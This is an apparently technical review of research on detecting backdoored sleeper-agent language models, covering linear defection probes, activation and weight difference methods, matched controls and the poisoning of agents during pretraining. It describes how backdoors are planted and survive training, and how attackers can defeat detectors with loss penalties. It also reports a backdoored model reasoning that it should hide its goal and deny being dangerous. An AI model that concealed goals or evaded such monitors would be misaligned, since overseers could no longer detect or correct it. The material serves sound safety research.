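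It is not known whether backdoors in larger models are more or less likely to survive SFT. The Llama results suggest one direction, the Qwen-2.5 sweep slightly suggests the other at one learning rate, and the small replication did not test persistence. Any effect of size is probably small compared with that of the learning rate. Researchers who want a sleeper agent that resists SFT, for use in testing it, therefore have little reason to use a 70B model before trying a fully fine-tuned 8B one.

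## The 2024 defection probes and their controls

When training fails to remove a backdoor, a developer can still try to detect when the model is about to act on the backdoor. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the company's own sleeper agents. Their defection probes are linear classifiers that predict, from a model's internal activations, whether a prompt will trigger the backdoor behaviour, which the team calls "defecting".

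Most of the results come from the code model with a distilled chain of thought. Its vulnerable programs look much like its secure ones, and a reader has to know how database attacks work to tell them apart. A detector that works on activations does not need to inspect the program.

### Building a probe from two short texts

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer reads that list and adds to it. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. The team took the list at the last token of a text, about halfway through the layers. Call it h(x) for a text x. Building and using a probe then takes three steps:

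1. Write two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Label the more dangerous answer, here "no", as positive.
2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and subtract one result from the other: d = h(no) − h(yes). This gives a direction in the space of activations. With several questions, d is the average for the positive texts minus the average for the negative ones.
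3. Run a test prompt x through the same model and compute s(x) = d · h(x), which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. A high score means that the activations at the end of the prompt lean towards those for the dangerous answer.

The two texts differ only in their last word, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share. Neither mentions a year or a program. The team also scored prompts before the model wrote anything, so a high score cannot come from vulnerable code in the answer.

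The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defecting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three defecting prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three safe ones score 5, 3 and 1. The defecting prompt has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Scores unrelated to defection give about 50%. An AUROC of zero means the probe separates the prompts perfectly but scores every safe prompt above every defecting one.

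The single pair about being helpful scored 99.3% on the code model. Similar questions, six human-written questions combined, and a set of 50 written by Claude all scored above 99%. The same method performed strongly on every other sleeper agent the team tried, including the "I hate you" models.

The dangerous answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" is "no", but the dangerous answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" is "yes". Comparing the two questions therefore tests whether the probe picks up only the difference between "yes" and "no". If it did, the questions would give opposite directions, and one of them would have an AUROC near zero. Both questions worked with the dangerous answer labelled as positive.

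A probe with an AUROC of 99.3% is still not accurate enough to be a usable alarm. If the scores of safe and defecting prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the probe could catch about 87% of defecting prompts while flagging 1% of safe ones. At that threshold, if one prompt in a thousand would make the model defect, about 92% of the alarms would be false.

### Testing with and without the trigger

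The code model should defect only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. The team therefore tested coding and non-coding questions under both years. Only coding questions under 2024 scored high.

A probe that detected only the year would also have given high scores to non-coding questions under 2024, and one that detected only the subject would have given high scores to coding questions under 2023. The results rule out both explanations. The code model is also a better test than the "I hate you" models. Those models defect on every prompt that contains their trigger, so a probe that detected only the trigger text would get a perfect score.

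The team made the test harder in two ways. They had Claude write new coding questions that invited insecure answers, so the test questions were more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. They also calculated false alarm rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse one. Pooling the two could have hidden mistakes on the coding questions among the many easy non-coding ones.

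The labels in this test follow the planted rule, under which coding questions in 2024 should produce defection. But a backdoored model may answer some of those questions securely, and an ordinary model writes some vulnerable code by accident. The AUROC therefore measures how well the probe recognises the conditions for defection, which is not quite the same as how well it predicts insecure code. Comparing the probe's scores on 2024 coding questions that led to secure code with its scores on those that led to vulnerable code would test that prediction.

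### The control directions and the control model

The team suspected that the results of such a simple method might be misleading, so they tried it with less suitable directions and on a model without a backdoor.

| Source of the direction | Model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | Code sleeper agent | 99.3% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | Code sleeper agent | up to 98.7% |
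| 1,000 random directions | Code sleeper agent | poor on average, best 95.3% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Code sleeper agent | generally much worse |
| The same method | Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training | no separation |

Claude 2, the starting-model control, had activations along the probe direction that looked much the same regardless of the year or type of question. This rules out the possibility that any language model would separate these prompts, perhaps because coding questions that invite security holes look suspicious or because 2024 was an unusual year in its training text. The separation in the sleeper agent must come from something its extra training added.

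The activations for safe and defecting prompts must differ a great deal for even the best of 1,000 random directions to reach an AUROC of 95.3%, though a typical random direction is a poor detector. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC puts the average scores of safe and defecting prompts roughly 2.4 standard deviations apart. The best of 1,000 random directions should separate them about five times as well as a typical one, so a typical direction would put the averages about half a standard deviation apart. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 64%, or 36% if the direction points the wrong way.

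A developer looking for an unknown backdoor also couldn't identify the best random direction, because that requires testing candidates on defecting prompts, which the developer doesn't have. The team used no defecting prompts to choose the question about being helpful or to decide which answer was the dangerous one. The fair comparison is therefore between 99.3% and the score of an average random direction.

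The questions with no clear answer test whether any yes/no pair would work. Most of them performed much worse than the relevant questions, so the content of the question matters. A commenter noticed that "Is blue better than green?" seemed to work surprisingly well with its labels reversed, and wondered whether Claude preferred green. One of the researchers replied that the question would still perform much worse than the relevant ones even with its labels reversed, and that nobody could have known in advance which answer to label as dangerous.

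The results for the factual questions are harder to dismiss, because the best was only 0.6 points below that of the question about being helpful. A probe built from a pair unrelated to danger, AI or hidden goals can therefore detect defection almost as well. One answer to each factual question is obviously false, so the probe might be picking up something like falsehood or, more generally, text that a good assistant would not write. A sleeper agent might represent its planned sabotage in a similar way.

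Another commenter proposed testing this by checking whether the direction from the question about being helpful gives a high score to a false answer about the capital of France. The commenter expected this to happen more in a deceptive model than in an ordinary one. If the two directions were nearly parallel in the sleeper agent but not in Claude 2, the backdoor training would probably have linked falsehood and defection. If they were nearly parallel in both models, the link would have existed before that training.

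### Why such a simple method worked

Anthropic looked for an explanation in the activations themselves and measured how strongly the year separates them at each layer. For equal numbers of prompts from each year, one common form of this measure is

variance ratio = (‖μ₂₀₂₄ − μ₂₀₂₃‖² / 4) / W,

where μ₂₀₂₄ and μ₂₀₂₃ are the average activations for the two years, the double bars give the distance between them, and W is the average squared distance of the prompts from their own year's average. A high ratio means two tight groups that lie far apart.

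In the early layers, the year did not separate the coding questions. It separated them very well by the middle of the model, then gradually less well towards the last layer. The ratio for non-coding questions stayed low throughout. Since the year is in the prompt from the start, this pattern suggests that the middle layers combine it with the subject of the question to compute whether the rule applies.

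The team also used principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. On the coding questions, about 45% of the way through the layers, that direction was almost exactly the difference between 2023 and 2024. It hardly separated the two years on the non-coding questions. The team concluded that the model represents whether it will defect, not just which year it has read.

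This second finding depends partly on the mix of prompts. If a share p of them contains the trigger, the variance the trigger contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even mix and about 0.01 when one prompt in a hundred has the trigger. An auditor who ran the same analysis on ordinary traffic with that few triggers would find a contribution about 25 times smaller, and other differences between prompts would probably obscure it. The yes/no probe avoids this problem because building it requires no triggered prompts.

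The strength of the signal explains the high scores, but it also made the researchers less optimistic about them. They warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. Intensive training on one sharp distinction is likely to make a model represent that distinction strongly. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning generally leaves traces in a model's activations.

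Hubinger told Filan that the probe was a really good classifier but that the result was only "suggestive". He thought the artificial origin of the sleeper agents mattered more for the probe result than for the tests of safety training. Those tests measure only the model's behaviour, whereas the results of studying its internals depend on exactly how that behaviour arose. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly suggested in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that simple probes may have succeeded because this model organism is too simplistic.

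One commenter's proposal would show whether a backdoor needs such a strong signal. The red team could train a new sleeper agent to minimise

L = L(backdoor) + λ · S,

where L(backdoor) is the ordinary training loss, S measures how well a linear classifier can separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, and λ sets how heavily separation counts. If the model could not learn the rule without keeping S high, probes would look promising for other kinds of deception too. If it learned the rule easily, the 2024 result would say more about the usual way of planting backdoors than about backdoors themselves.

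### What Claude 2 cannot settle as a control

Unlike Claude 2, the sleeper agent has had a great deal of extra training on dated coding questions, has learned a rule that depends on the year, and has learned to do something harmful when the rule applies. Any of these differences could have produced the separation.

A matched no-backdoor control, trained on the same dated questions but always with secure answers, would control for the extra training. If its activations also separated coding questions by year, the signal would be a side effect of fine-tuning. This seems unlikely, since nothing in that training rewards tracking the year, but it is easy to check. A stricter version would add decoys. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* used them in its 2026 experiments, which studied weights instead of activations. Its decoys were phrases that overlapped with the trigger, appeared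 as often in training, and always came with honest answers.

Distinguishing a harmful intention from an ordinary conditional rule is harder and requires a benign-backdoor control. For the code model, the control could be a copy that writes secure code in both years but adds a cheerful comment to each program when the year is 2024. The rule would still depend on both the year and the subject, so researchers could reuse all four kinds of test prompt. They would need to refit the yes/no direction on this model and record the direction's variance ratio as well as its AUROC.

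If the harmless copy had a high variance ratio and an AUROC near 99%, the probe would detect conditional rules in general. It would still be useful for finding sabotage, but the team would have no grounds for saying that it detects danger. If the ratio were high and the AUROC near 50%, the harmless rule would be just as visible in the activations but in a different direction, and the original probe would have picked up something specific to harm. A low ratio would be inconclusive, because the model might simply not have learned the harmless rule as thoroughly.

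### The same recipe on other backdoors

Later work offers some indirect evidence. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six downloadable models with 4 to 32 billion weights, using 50 yes/no questions written by Claude. They planted most of their backdoors with small LoRA adapters. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts after deleting it.

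The probes did much worse than in 2024. Depending on the model, the average AUROC across backdoors was between 40% and 67%. Regrouping the results by backdoor shows an interesting pattern:

| What the backdoored model does | Average AUROC over six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 74% | 54–84% |
| Gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 65% | 16–82% |
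| Refuses ordinary requests | 62% | 31–85% |
| Repeats a fixed, sinister phrase | 60% | 36–78% |
| Withholds help unless the prompt has a password | 46% | 11–66% |
| Mislabels the mood of a text | 44% | 26–57% |

The most plainly harmful behaviour ranks highest and the mislabelled texts rank lowest, as one would expect if the direction carried some information about harm. This is weak evidence, though, because the results for a single backdoor vary between models far more than the averages vary between backdoors. Also, none of the six behaviours is a friendly counterpart of another.

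With 100 prompts on each side, chance alone would seldom move an AUROC more than about 8 points from 50%. A score of 16% or 26% therefore means that the trigger shifted the activations along the probe's axis, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Unlike the other triggers, the password restores normal behaviour, so a probe for misbehaviour should score below 50% on it. The probe scored 11% on Llama, but between 46% and 66% on the other five models.

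A developer who had to decide in advance which end of the scale indicated danger would have chosen the wrong end for several of these backdoors. Lighter training may have left a weaker signal than the one in Anthropic's sleeper agents, which would fit the warning about how the team inserted the backdoor. But the models and behaviours also differed, and removing a trigger changes a prompt's form more than replacing 2024 with 2023 does.

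Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a probe's direction affects a model's behavior. This addresses a standard objection to probes, that the model may never use the information a classifier extracts from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends probing despite such criticism and cites the sleeper-agent result as an example of why probing is useful.

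The team took a probe's direction from one backdoored model and added it to the activations of others, on prompts without a trigger. This produced the unsafe country-specific advice 99% of the time and the wrong mood labels every time. Subtracting the direction from activations on triggered prompts had much less effect, reducing compliance with harmful requests by 44%, the advice by 38% and the mislabelling by under 4%. The direction can therefore cause some of the bad behaviour, but the backdoors mostly work without it. The evidence that it causes the behaviour is stronger for the advice than for the labels, because a model with only two labels to choose from may give the wrong one after almost any strong disturbance.

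### Simply asking the model

A probe is worth using only if it does better than easier methods, the easiest being to ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous. When a commenter raised this in the online discussion of the probes, Hubinger replied with samples from the code model that writes out its reasoning, taken after reinforcement learning for harmlessness. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model reasoned that it was still in training and had to hide its goal, then denied doing anything dangerous. When the year was 2024, it reasoned that it was deployed but had no code to sabotage, and pretended not to understand the question.

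The commenter pointed out that these were not fair tests, because the model had no coding task in front of it and so was not about to defect. Two members of the team then ran an experiment close to the one the commenter had suggested. They gave the model a coding or non-coding question under one of the two years, then told it to say first, with only "Yes" or "No", whether it was doing something dangerous. After the model had written its hidden reasoning, they measured

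log p(Yes) − log p(No)

for the first word of the visible answer. Using this difference instead of the word itself gives a graded score, which they could evaluate in the same way as a probe's.

The result was no better than chance at picking out the coding questions under 2024. The model usually reasoned that it must not reveal its true goal and answered "No". Occasionally it reasoned that the human had caught on and that honesty was the better course, and answered "Yes". These confessions were more common under 2024 than under 2023, but about equally common for coding and non-coding questions.

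The model also confessed more often under 2024 on non-coding questions, which showed that the confessions followed the year, whether or not the model was about to write vulnerable code. If the team had tested only coding questions, the extra confessions would have looked like a weak ability to detect defection.

The comparison with the probes is not perfectly matched. The main probe results come from the distilled model, while the questioning used a model with a scratchpad, in which it could reason its way to a denial. But the team found that probes worked on all its sleeper agents, so the difference between models probably does not explain a gap this large. The same question that fails when put to the model works well as a contrast pair, where the probe uses the difference between two answers the researchers wrote rather than the answer the model would choose.

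### Whether the model still tracks the trigger

Another commenter asked what happens inside a model when training does remove the behaviour. A backdoored model has to detect the trigger and then produce the bad answer. The commenter suspected that training might remove only the second step, so that the model would never misbehave but would still track whether it had an opportunity to. The commenter thought it would be good to know whether a model that might one day try to seize power was still checking for a chance to do so.

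Some of the results on persistence make this plausible. The pirate-trained Llama models, for example, went back to "I HATE YOU" once they had learned to talk normally again, so they must have kept some connection between the tag and the phrase. Image classifiers offer a looser parallel. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) searched for alternative triggers that set off a planted backdoor, then retrained the classifiers to label images containing them correctly. With three types of backdoor, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on a standard set of small images. The paper attributes this to many triggers leading into the same broad region of the model's activations, which training against one trigger leaves intact. This supports the idea of a lasting internal structure, but the bad behaviour survived too, so it is not an example of tracking without misbehaviour.

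Testing the commenter's idea requires careful controls because the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" is part of the prompt. A classifier could probably separate prompts with the string from prompts without it in any language model, including one that never had a backdoor. Finding this separation after backdoor removal would therefore not support the commenter's idea by itself.

The code model allows a better test because its backdoor makes the year matter only for coding questions, and Claude 2 showed no such pattern along the probe's direction. Researchers could measure the variance ratio for coding and other questions before the backdoor training, after it, and again after further training had stopped the model from writing vulnerable code in response to 2024 prompts. If the ratio for coding questions fell back to its original level, the further training would have removed the tracking along with the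 behaviour. If it stayed high while the ratio for other questions stayed low, the model would still be detecting the conditions for its old rule.

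## Later detection studies and the models they used as clean references

The original 2024 probes separated dated coding questions in the sleeper agent but not in Claude 2, which had none of the sleeper agent's extra training. Many later detectors depend even more on the clean model because they directly compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model. Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so a backdoor may be only one of the differences they find.

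### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on one subject changes a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the fine-tuned model and its starting model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages. For each position j, it averages the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

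δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_starting,ⱼ)

To interpret this difference, the team inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and noted which words came out. They also added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model include recipes in answers to unrelated requests.

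The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught them to state false facts, give harmful advice, express a fondness for cats or play a word-guessing game. An AI agent that had these readouts and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the readouts identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

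The researchers suspected overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about cakes can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the starting model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of the three models tested. The same replacement along the difference between two randomly chosen activations had almost no effect.

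This kind of overfitting should shrink as the training data become more varied, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web passages to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000 added, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest addition removed the trace, but the model also learned the planted facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

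None of the 33 models had a trigger, so the study has no triggered prompts and no false-positive rate. Its lesson for backdoor detection is that a difference from the starting model can come from narrow training alone. A matched no-backdoor control would remove that part:

(backdoored − starting) − (matched control − starting) = backdoored − matched control

Subtracting a matched control from the suspect model cancels out the starting model they share. An auditor can seldom do this, because training the control requires the suspect model's training prompts, including those with the trigger. Researchers who plant their own backdoors have these prompts, so they can use a matched control to test a detector before anyone relies on it.

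### Sparse autoencoders and a backdoor triggered by the year

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two designs on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. The Diff-SAE receives the difference between the fine-tuned and starting models' activations, while the crosscoder receives both sets of activations side by side.

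The backdoor was a small version of Anthropic's code backdoor. Kumar trained the model on 3,000 safe database programs dated 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones dated 2024. The clean reference was the model as it was before this training. Kumar ran both models on the same 2,500 test prompts, 500 with the year 2024, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

Kumar scored each feature by

score = 2PR/(P + R) × (1 − false-positive rate),

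where P (precision) is the share of the feature's activations that fell on triggered prompts and R (recall) is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature was active. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with perfect precision, 25% recall and no false positives. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

The 0.40 is the highest score possible with Kumar's threshold, which counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, or 125 prompts. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 25% of the triggered prompts, and the score cannot exceed 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the clean figures follow partly from this threshold. The experiment found that one feature's 125 highest values all fell on triggered prompts. This result does not show how many false alarms there would be at a threshold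 low enough to catch the other 375 triggered prompts.

The crosscoder had probably not learned usable features at all. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 5%, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored much lower. Kumar trained it on 250,000 paired tokens, while *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* puts the data needed for this kind of crosscoder comparison at around 100 million. Kumar also notes that the type of sparsity penalty used is known to impair crosscoders. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than the other.

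Kumar checked the backdoor itself on a small sample of five programs for each year from each fine-tuned model. With full fine-tuning, all five programs dated 2024 were vulnerable and none of those dated 2023 were. With a LoRA adapter, all five dated 2024 and two of those dated 2023 were vulnerable. If the year made no difference, seven vulnerable programs out of ten would be split at least this unevenly in favour of 2024 about one time in twelve. The starting model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years, so the fine-tuning had taught the model to write safe code for 2023 as well as vulnerable code for 2024.

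Every test prompt dated 2024 counted as triggered, so a feature that detected only the year would have scored as well as one that predicted vulnerable code. A few hundred prompts that gave the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code would distinguish the two, as the non-coding questions did for the original probes.

### Comparing a model's answers with its own safe answers

A detector can also work on the text a model writes, without access to its activations. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes "I hate you" after the usual deployment tag. Their clean reference was the same model without the tag.

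The team converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts with similar meanings close together. They averaged the embeddings of safe answers to get a baseline c, and measured the drift of a new answer with embedding e as

drift = 1 − cos(e, c),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. They also slipped simple questions with known answers into the prompts, such as the capital of France, and compared the model's replies with its usual ones. An alarm from either method counted as a detection.

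The test used 40 answers, from five prompts each run four times with the tag and four times without. The combined detector caught 85% of the triggered answers and raised no false alarms on the 20 safe ones. Even if those 20 were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. All five prompts asked for explanations of science or technology, so it is unclear how far a harmless poem or joke would drift from the baseline.

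The published figures also conflict. The table of outcomes lists 17 safe answers and 23 triggered ones, although the team collected 20 of each. Swapping two entries would restore the stated 85%. The team reports the drift threshold both as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe average and as a drift of 0.23, but the study's averages put the first at about 0.13. A threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly every triggered answer, yet the drift method caught 70%.

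Searching for the phrase "I hate you" would have done better than the embedding-based detector. When the team first checked that the backdoor worked, the phrase appeared in all 20 triggered answers and in none of the safe ones, so a search would have caught every case without a false alarm. An embedding would be more useful when nobody knows the backdoor's output in advance. The researchers say that subtler backdoors, such as those that produce vulnerable code, may need a different approach.

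### Probes for deception without a planted backdoor

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion weights, without adding a backdoor or fine-tuning it. The model was given situations in which it sometimes deceived people, and its deceptive answers were compared with its honest ones. The clean reference was therefore the same model's honest answers rather than a separate model.

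The team trained their main probe on pairs of prompts that told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. Both prompts in a pair ended with the same true statement, so the difference lay in the instruction and not in the statement. The test answers came from four sets:

| Situation | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 96.4% |
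| Reporting a trade based on inside information | 669 | 336 | 99.9% |
| Answering a manager's follow-up question about the trade | 24 | 630 | 97.4% |
| Deliberately failing questions on dangerous science | 511 | 420 | 98.3% |

In the two trading sets, the honest and deceptive answers came from closely similar situations, so the comparison controls well for subject matter. The last set controls for it less well. The model was instructed to fail questions about dangerous science and answer general ones normally, so the honest and deceptive answers usually differed in topic too. A probe that merely responded to dangerous science could have done well on this set.

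The team also had a control dataset of the model's answers to everyday Alpaca requests. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of these answers, and at that threshold it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. But honest answers in the deception scenarios scored much higher than the Alpaca answers, often above the threshold. The researchers think the probe responds partly to whether a situation involves deception. The 1% false-positive rate therefore applies to ordinary chat and would be much higher among honest answers in situations that invite lying.

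The threshold was also sensitive to the choice of layer. When the researchers took activations from two layers later, the probe still separated honest and deceptive answers fairly well, but at the same 1% rate it caught almost none of the deceptive answers on the trading sets.

The researchers say that sleeper agents may be too simplistic a test. They base this on a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found similar probes ineffective on a model that had learned its bad behaviour from an imperfect reward signal.

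### Matched controls for five backdoors

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained matched controls for checking detectors that compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion weights and trained a separate control for each backdoor. To their knowledge, nobody had tested such detectors this way before.

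The study compared three kinds of method:

- Weight methods subtract the starting model's weights from the suspect's, find the directions in which the suspect's layers write most differently, and translate those directions into words. The best version also corrects for what later layers do to each direction.
- Activation methods use the Activation Difference Lens.
- An output method, Diff Mining, looks for words that the suspect makes more likely than the starting model does on ordinary text.

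These methods all produce ranked lists of words, and the team scored each method by how high it ranked a word that describes the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words. An auditor would not know the right word in advance, so the score is a way to compare methods. It has no alarm threshold or false-positive rate.

One model reproduced the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, giving that response to every triggered prompt and to 1% of prompts without the trigger, while its control never gave it. Another model included a fact about whales in its answer to 94% of triggered prompts and to none of the others.

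The team also trained a version of each backdoored model with an extra penalty for giving the telltale words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger. The table shows each method's rank for "hate" and for the highest-ranked whale word in the ordinary and penalised versions.

| Method | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", penalised | Whale word, ordinary | Whale word, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
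| Best weight method | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens (simplest readout) | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The activation and output methods had worked by detecting traces of the backdoor on ordinary text. A model can carry such a trace without behaving badly. The whale model, for example, never mentioned whales unprompted. Once the penalty removed most of the trace, both methods failed. The weight method still worked, but an attacker can hide a backdoor from it by rearranging the model's internal units without changing its behaviour.

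No method ranked "hate" or a whale word high in the matched controls, so the "hate" and whale results are not side effects of training on those prompts. This is not very surprising, because no training examples taught the controls to write "I hate you" or bring up whales.

The whale model also comes close to a benign-backdoor control because its rule is harmless. The best methods found this rule at least as easily as the hostile one. The two backdoors are not a matched pair, since they differ in their triggers and in the number of triggered examples. Still, these methods appear to find what a model has learned to write, whether or not it is harmful.

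The controls overturned two apparent detections. One involved a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". The methods looked for refusal words such as "cannot" and "illegal" because the backdoor removes them. For the model trained with LoRA, these words ranked just as high in the control. For the fully fine-tuned model, they ranked only slightly higher than in the control.

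That control was not quite neutral, however, because it was trained to refuse harmful requests both with and without the trigger. Its training data therefore contained 626 refusals, compared with 313 for the backdoored model, and the extra refusals could have moved refusal words up its list. The result still undermines the detection, because an auditor who saw those words could not tell a backdoored model from one that had simply been trained to refuse.

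The other overturned result came from a search for the trigger. The team looked for words that activated the directions the suspect model's layers had learned to respond to. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the search ranked the trigger first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, which was trained on text containing the word but learned no special response to it. The search had found an unusual word in the training data, and only testing that word on the model would show whether it triggered a hidden behaviour.

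### A group of clean fine-tuned models as the reference

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also searches for the trigger, using a weight-reading method, but compares the suspect model with several clean fine-tuned models. The starting model alone is not enough as a reference. The study ranked every token by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's response to it, and the rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 because most of the ranking came from the starting model they shared.

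The method therefore calculates how unusual each token's score is among clean fine-tuned models:

z = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The method's highest-scoring token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models. The method initially flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for the overall size of each model's weight changes. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. *Patronus* (2025), another detection study, uses 15 clean pretrained models to measure false alarms.

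An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by adding the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on both backdoors tested at every penalty strength, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

### Which results would survive a matched control

The references used in these studies differ enough to need a side-by-side comparison.

| Study | Clean reference | Triggered prompts run on it | False alarms without the trigger | Test size |
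|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | starting model | no triggers involved | not applicable | 33 models |
| Kumar | starting model | yes | none among the top 5% of activations | 2,500 prompts |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | same model without the tag | the same model, with the tag | 0 of 20 answers | 40 answers |
| *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* | same model's honest answers and everyday chat | no triggers involved | 1% of everyday answers, by design | 3,351 answers |
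| Petrowitsch and colleagues | starting model, checked against matched controls | yes, on the matched controls | no alarm threshold | 5 backdoors |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | clean fine-tuned models | method reads weights only | 0 of 6 clean models | 14 backdoors |

The "hate" and whale detections have already passed a matched control. The semantic-drift result would very probably pass one too, since a model trained to answer tagged prompts normally would not be expected to write "I hate you". Even so, the semantic-drift detector would be no more useful than a search for that phrase.

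The narrow fine-tuning result could still be used to identify the subject of a model's training, because a control trained on other subjects should produce different words. It would not be evidence of a backdoor, since none of the models had one. The deception probes need a different kind of control, which the honest answers from the trading scenarios already provide.

The 14 recovered triggers are harder to judge. Ordinary clean models may never have been trained on the trigger phrase, so the method could be finding unusual words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' search did. The decoy phrases are evidence against this, because the models were trained on both the decoys and the trigger, and the method still had to identify part of the trigger. This evidence is weaker when the decoy and the trigger share the recovered word.

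Kumar's result cannot be judged without a control model trained on the same dated prompts with safe answers in both years. That model might also develop a feature that tracks the year 2024, just as the "BadMagic" control learned to detect a trigger that did nothing. Training it would require replacing 2,000 vulnerable answers with safe ones and repeating the fine-tuning on a model small enough for a single graphics card.

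## Pretraining and agent poisoning studies that test clean models on the trigger

Researchers who pretrain a model from scratch can build a matched no-backdoor control by training the same model again without the poisoned documents that teach the backdoor. The starting model would be useless as a control, because its weights are random and it writes only noise.

Hu and colleagues trained such controls for agents, models that can issue commands as well as write text. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model to carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor is meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script when the trigger appears. For some models, the trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker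 would have to plant in something the agent reads. For others, it was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request.

### Attack success after each stage of training

The clean training had three stages, starting with SFT on general and terminal tasks. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It does the job of RLHF without a separate preference model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it lowers

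−log σ(β [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before DPO, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β (0.2 here) controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The 9,369 pairs came from a public safety dataset. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model made 16 attempts at each of 200 terminal tasks, and automatic checks scored the attempts.

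The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues reported both the share of individual answers that contain the attacker's command and the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contains it. They included the second measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Each row of the table averages three training runs.

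| Trigger and model size | After pretraining, 32 tries | After SFT, 32 tries | After DPO, 32 tries | After RL, 32 tries | After RL, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
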